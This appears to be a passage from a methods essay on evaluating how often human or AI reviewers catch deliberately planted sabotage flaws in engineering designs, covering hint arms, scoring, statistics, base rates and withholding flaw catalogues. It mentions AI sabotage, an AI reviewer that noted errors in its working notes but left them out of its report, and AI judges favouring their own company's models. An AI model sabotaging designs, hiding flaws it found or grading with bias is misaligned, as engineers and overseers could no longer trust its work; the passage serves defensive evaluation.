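The organisers divide reviewers at random into three groups, or arms. The unprompted arm receives the specification, the design and the results of the routine checks. The second arm also learns which class of flaw to consider, such as fatigue. The third learns the exact condition, such as a 17 kN shock after 12 years of corrosion. No reviewer sees both versions of a pair or works on the same pair in two arms.

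Comparing the first and third arms separates anticipation from detection, as the catch-rate formula requires. The middle arm helps identify a remedy. If naming the class raises the catch rate almost as much as naming the condition, a short checklist may be enough. If naming the class hardly helps, reviewers probably need better load data or more training in choosing tests.

Reviewers of sound designs must receive the same hints. Otherwise, anyone told to consider fatigue would know that the bracket had a fatigue flaw. Comparing reviews of sound designs with and without hints also shows whether hints cause more false alarms, which would matter to a company planning to introduce a checklist.

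Every arm should also get the same general instruction. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, cites an earlier finding by Liu and Shah that language models were poor at spotting flaws when reviewing a whole paper, but did better when asked specifically for errors. If only the hinted reviewers were told they were looking for sabotage, the organisers couldn't tell whether the hinted condition or the warning had helped.

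All reviewers get the same budget, for instance four hours and 40 simulation runs. Without a limit, an AI reviewer could find the flaw by trying thousands of conditions. That ability may be valuable, but it is weak evidence of how the reviewer would perform when each run of a detailed model takes a day. Repeating the unprompted arm with 400 runs would show how much the catch rate depends on the budget.

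The set also needs designs with honest errors, which organisers can collect from early drafts by engineers and AI systems. Finding an honest error counts as a catch, and the organisers can compare how often reviewers catch honest errors and planted ones.

### What earns credit for a catch

A reviewer gets credit for naming either the cause of the failure or a revealing condition. "This bracket looks weak" is not enough. For named conditions, the organisers can do most of the marking by simulation. They enter the reviewer's condition into the hidden model and give credit if the flawed version fails and the sound one holds. Reviewers get no credit for naming a 14 kN shock, which both toy brackets survive, or a 27 kN shock, which breaks both. Each reviewer should have a limit of perhaps three findings, so that nobody can score by listing every condition they can think of.

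Without this rule, a reviewer who rejects nearly everything would look skilled. In Mahmud's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy designs buggy, but correctly explained only 41%. Most models did much better, and across all 12 models, 94% of correct "buggy" verdicts also correctly identified the defect.

Marking a written cause requires judgement. Mahmud used two AI judges from different companies, which agreed on 93% of the explanations, but both gave higher marks to models from their own company, one of them by up to 9 percentage points. A third model settled disagreements. A human checked the 50 explanations marked as false claims and confirmed 48. For the bracket, an engineer should also check a sample of the explanations that received credit.

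Reviewers sometimes notice a flaw but leave it out of their report. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes this in a test with 115 scientific papers, each containing one planted error. The best system, also called ProReviewer, reported 27% of the errors, and some of its misses were errors it had identified in its working notes. Only the final report should count towards the catch rate, because engineers can't fix a flaw recorded only in notes they never see. The notes are still worth keeping because they show whether a reviewer missed a flaw or noticed it without reporting it, and the two problems need different fixes.

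The order of questions on the form can affect the result. Mahmud's standard form asked for a verdict and then a reason. When he put the reason first and told models to trace the design step by step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs. The bracket form should likewise ask for the conditions and calculated margins before the verdict.

### Enough reviews in each class

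If reviewers catch 12 degradation flaws in 100 reviews, the 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate runs from about 7% to 20%. The Wilson method suits small samples better than the usual normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared interval methods and also found Wilson among the best for pass/fail results.

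Now suppose the organisers plant 100 flaws in the proportions of the earlier toy mix, so only five involve degradation, and reviewers catch none of the five. A true catch rate of 12% would produce this result more than half the time (0.88⁵ = 53%). The largest catch rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%

The normal approximation would give an interval from 0% to 0%. Dividing three by the number of trials would give a limit of 60%, but this rule works well only for larger samples. Some software gives 52% because its "95% interval" leaves 2.5% on each side, even though a count of zero has only one uncertain side. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that such a limit has 97.5% confidence.

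Bayesian methods don't remove the difficulty. A prior that treats all catch rates as equally likely gives an upper limit of 39%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, gives 31%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, note that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommend using whatever real information is available. Hardly any exists for degradation flaws, so each class needs its own sample.

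About 100 reviews per class in each arm are enough to distinguish a very poor catch rate from a moderate one. Finer comparisons need more reviews, and the organisers need about 160 in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 24%.

The reviews also have to cover many different flaws. When Mahmud asked three AI models for five answers to each case, all five agreed 93–94% of the time. If the runs always agreed, 100 runs on 20 degradation flaws would contain no more information than 20 runs, and the interval around a 12% catch rate would widen from 7–20% to 4–33%. AI reviewers make reviews easy to repeat, but the organisers still have to make new pairs.

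If the reviewers are human, paying for their time is most of the cost. Testing the three latent classes in each of three arms, plus nominal flaws in the unprompted arm, makes ten combinations. With 100 reviews of flawed designs and 100 of sound ones for each combination, plus 100 reviews of designs with honest errors, the total is 2,100 reviews. At four hours each, they would take one person about five years. A smaller evaluation should drop an arm or a class rather than make the remaining samples too small to be useful.

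### What an alarm means when sabotage is rare

About half of the designs in such an evaluation are flawed, but real sabotage is presumably much rarer. Suppose it affects 1 in 1,000 designs, and reviewers have a 12% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Of 100,000 designs, 100 are sabotaged and reviewers catch 12 of them. They also flag 5% of the 99,900 sound designs, or 4,995. The share of flagged designs that are sabotaged is

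12 / (12 + 4,995) = 0.24%

With these toy numbers, a company would investigate about 417 alarms for each sabotaged design it found. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about systems that watch for computer break-ins, and concludes that false alarms are the limiting factor in their performance.

| Catch rate (toy example) | False-alarm rate | Share of flagged designs that are sabotaged |
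|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5% | 0.24% |
| 100% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 12% | 1.8% | 0.66% |
| 12% | 0.1% | 10.7% |

The 1.8% in the third row is the lowest false-alarm rate in Mahmud's main test, where most models had far higher rates, up to 59%. Common causes of false alarms included misunderstood rules of the programming language and requirements that were not in the specification. For half of all alarms to be correct, the toy reviewers would need a false-alarm rate of 0.012%. Demonstrating that rate would take about 25,000 reviews of sound designs with no false alarms, which is more than any evaluation of this kind could run.

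The rule for credit also makes alarms easier to check, because another engineer can test the design under the condition the reviewer names. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the real catches and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. About 18% of the remaining alarms would then concern sabotaged designs. Some of the others may also be useful, because they may reveal honest latent errors. If 1% of all designs contain such errors, and reviewers catch them at the same 12% rate, the original alarms will include ten honest errors for every act of sabotage.

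### Inspections, load lists and realistic flaws

Organisers may disagree about whether a later inspection counts as catching the flaw. If a technician finds a crack in year eight and replaces the bracket, the flaw has done little harm. *Steel Buildings in Europe*, a guide to the European standards, explains that damage-tolerant design relies on prescribed inspections throughout the structure's life. But it calls for the safe-life method where a crack in one component could quickly bring down the structure, and inspections can't be relied on in those cases. A bracket that is too weak for a rare shock may also give inspectors nothing to find until it breaks.

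The evaluation should report flaws caught by reviewers separately from those caught by later inspections. Suppose reviewers catch 12% of fatigue flaws, and inspections would find 70% of the rest in time. The combined rate of 74% is a fairly good measure of the company's protection, but it greatly overstates how many flaws the reviewers catch. Inspections should count only if the specification already includes them, and the organisers have to calculate the inspections' success rate using the flawed bracket's own rate of crack growth.

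Another dispute is whether to give reviewers the design code's list of loads. The JRC report on the reliability of the European standards explains that they cover accidents and earthquakes as well as ordinary use. Having this list would make it easy for reviewers to anticipate some of the conditions that reveal flaws. But withholding it would make the test unrealistic, because working engineers can consult the code and AI systems may have learned it in training.

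Reviewers should therefore have the code's list of conditions, and the organisers should record whether the condition that reveals each flaw is on it. If reviewers catch 50% of the flaws with listed conditions and 5% of the others, they catch 27.5% of an equal mix. That average would reassure a company too much, because a saboteur can also read the code and choose flaws that only unlisted conditions reveal.

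It is harder to show that planted flaws are realistic. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning code, rated each bug from 1 to 5, where 1 meant overt sabotage with invented comments to justify it, and 4 or 5 meant the bug closely resembled an honest mistake. An evaluation could use such ratings to keep obvious flaws from raising the catch rate. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* tested realism more directly by showing experts 12 planted defects mixed with 12 natural ones, and the experts could not reliably tell which were which. With only 24 defects, though, a single expert would need at least 17 correct answers to do clearly better than guessing, so the test could miss a moderate difference between planted and natural defects.

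Planted flaws are often easier to find than natural ones. On 42 designs where Mahmud had both kinds of bug, the models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and only 9 of 504 that a program made by changing one operation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) likewise found that every review system it tested did worse on real mistakes in papers than on planted contradictions. But in *DataTrace* (2026), which tested AI agents on faults in data systems, GPT-5 identified the root cause of 70% of real faults and only 43% of planted ones. The three models tested ranked in the same order on planted and real faults, though three models and ten real incidents are weak evidence.

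A catch rate on planted flaws is therefore more trustworthy for comparing reviewers than for predicting how many real flaws they will catch. Honest errors aren't a perfect standard either, since a capable saboteur might produce flaws that resemble neither planted flaws nor honest errors. If the concern is AI sabotage, an AI should create at least some of the flaws, under the same specification and severity limits as a human.

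### Publishing the results without a catalogue of flaws

A complete public data set would let other researchers repeat the evaluation, but it would also give saboteurs tested flaws that routine checks don't reveal. Companies might also train AI reviewers on it, which could spoil the test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which uses prompts that make AI systems ignore their safety rules. They published the methods, scoring rubric and pooled results, but reserved the exact prompts for authorised auditors and researchers. They treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow.

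*BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how AI models handle dangerous biomedical questions, adds a middle layer by publishing sanitised descriptions of its scenarios, with placeholders for sensitive details. For the bracket, a sanitised entry could read "higher local stress; 5% of copies broken by year 11; passes the nominal case". The organisers would withhold the drawings, the position of each flaw and the saboteur's notes. They should also withhold catch rates for individual flaws, because a saboteur could use them to copy the flaws that are hardest to catch.

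Publishing catch rates for broad classes also carries some risk, since they show where reviewers are weakest. But any engineer could guess that slow ageing gets less attention than a routine load, and companies need the figures to improve their reviews. Maple and colleagues decided to publish the most sensitive detailed results only with margins of error, and withheld their own because they couldn't yet measure those margins properly. Under the same condition, a class with five reviews would be left out of the published results.

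A safe results table for the bracket evaluation might look like this. Each flawed class has 100 reviews per arm, and the sound designs have 400 reviews in the unprompted arm and 300 in each other arm.

| Designs (toy results) | Unprompted (95% interval) | Told the class | Told the condition | Unprompted reviews that covered a revealing condition | Average unprompted review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
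| Nominal flaws, caught | 90% (83–94%) | – | – | 100% | 2.1 hours, 12 runs |
| Rare-load flaws, caught | 32% (24–42%) | 52% | 80% | 40% | 3.4 hours, 31 runs |
| Fatigue flaws, caught | 21% (14–30%) | 45% | 70% | 30% | 3.6 hours, 28 runs |
| Degradation flaws, caught | 12% (7–20%) | 30% | 60% | 20% | 3.5 hours, 26 runs |
| Honest latent errors, caught | 18% (12–27%) | – | – | 26% | 3.3 hours, 27 runs |
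| Sound designs, wrongly flagged | 5% (3–8%) | 8% | 11% | – | 3.2 hours, 25 runs |

In these results, telling reviewers to consider degradation raises the catch rate from 12% to 30%, and telling them the exact condition raises it to 60%. About half of the reviewers who know to look for ageing therefore still choose a test that can't reveal it, such as dry heat for a part that moisture weakens. A checklist that only mentions degradation wouldn't help those reviewers. The hints also raise the false alarm rate, from 5% to 8% and then 11%. Reviewers of degradation flaws use an average of only 26 of their 40 simulation runs, so allowing more runs would probably not help them much.
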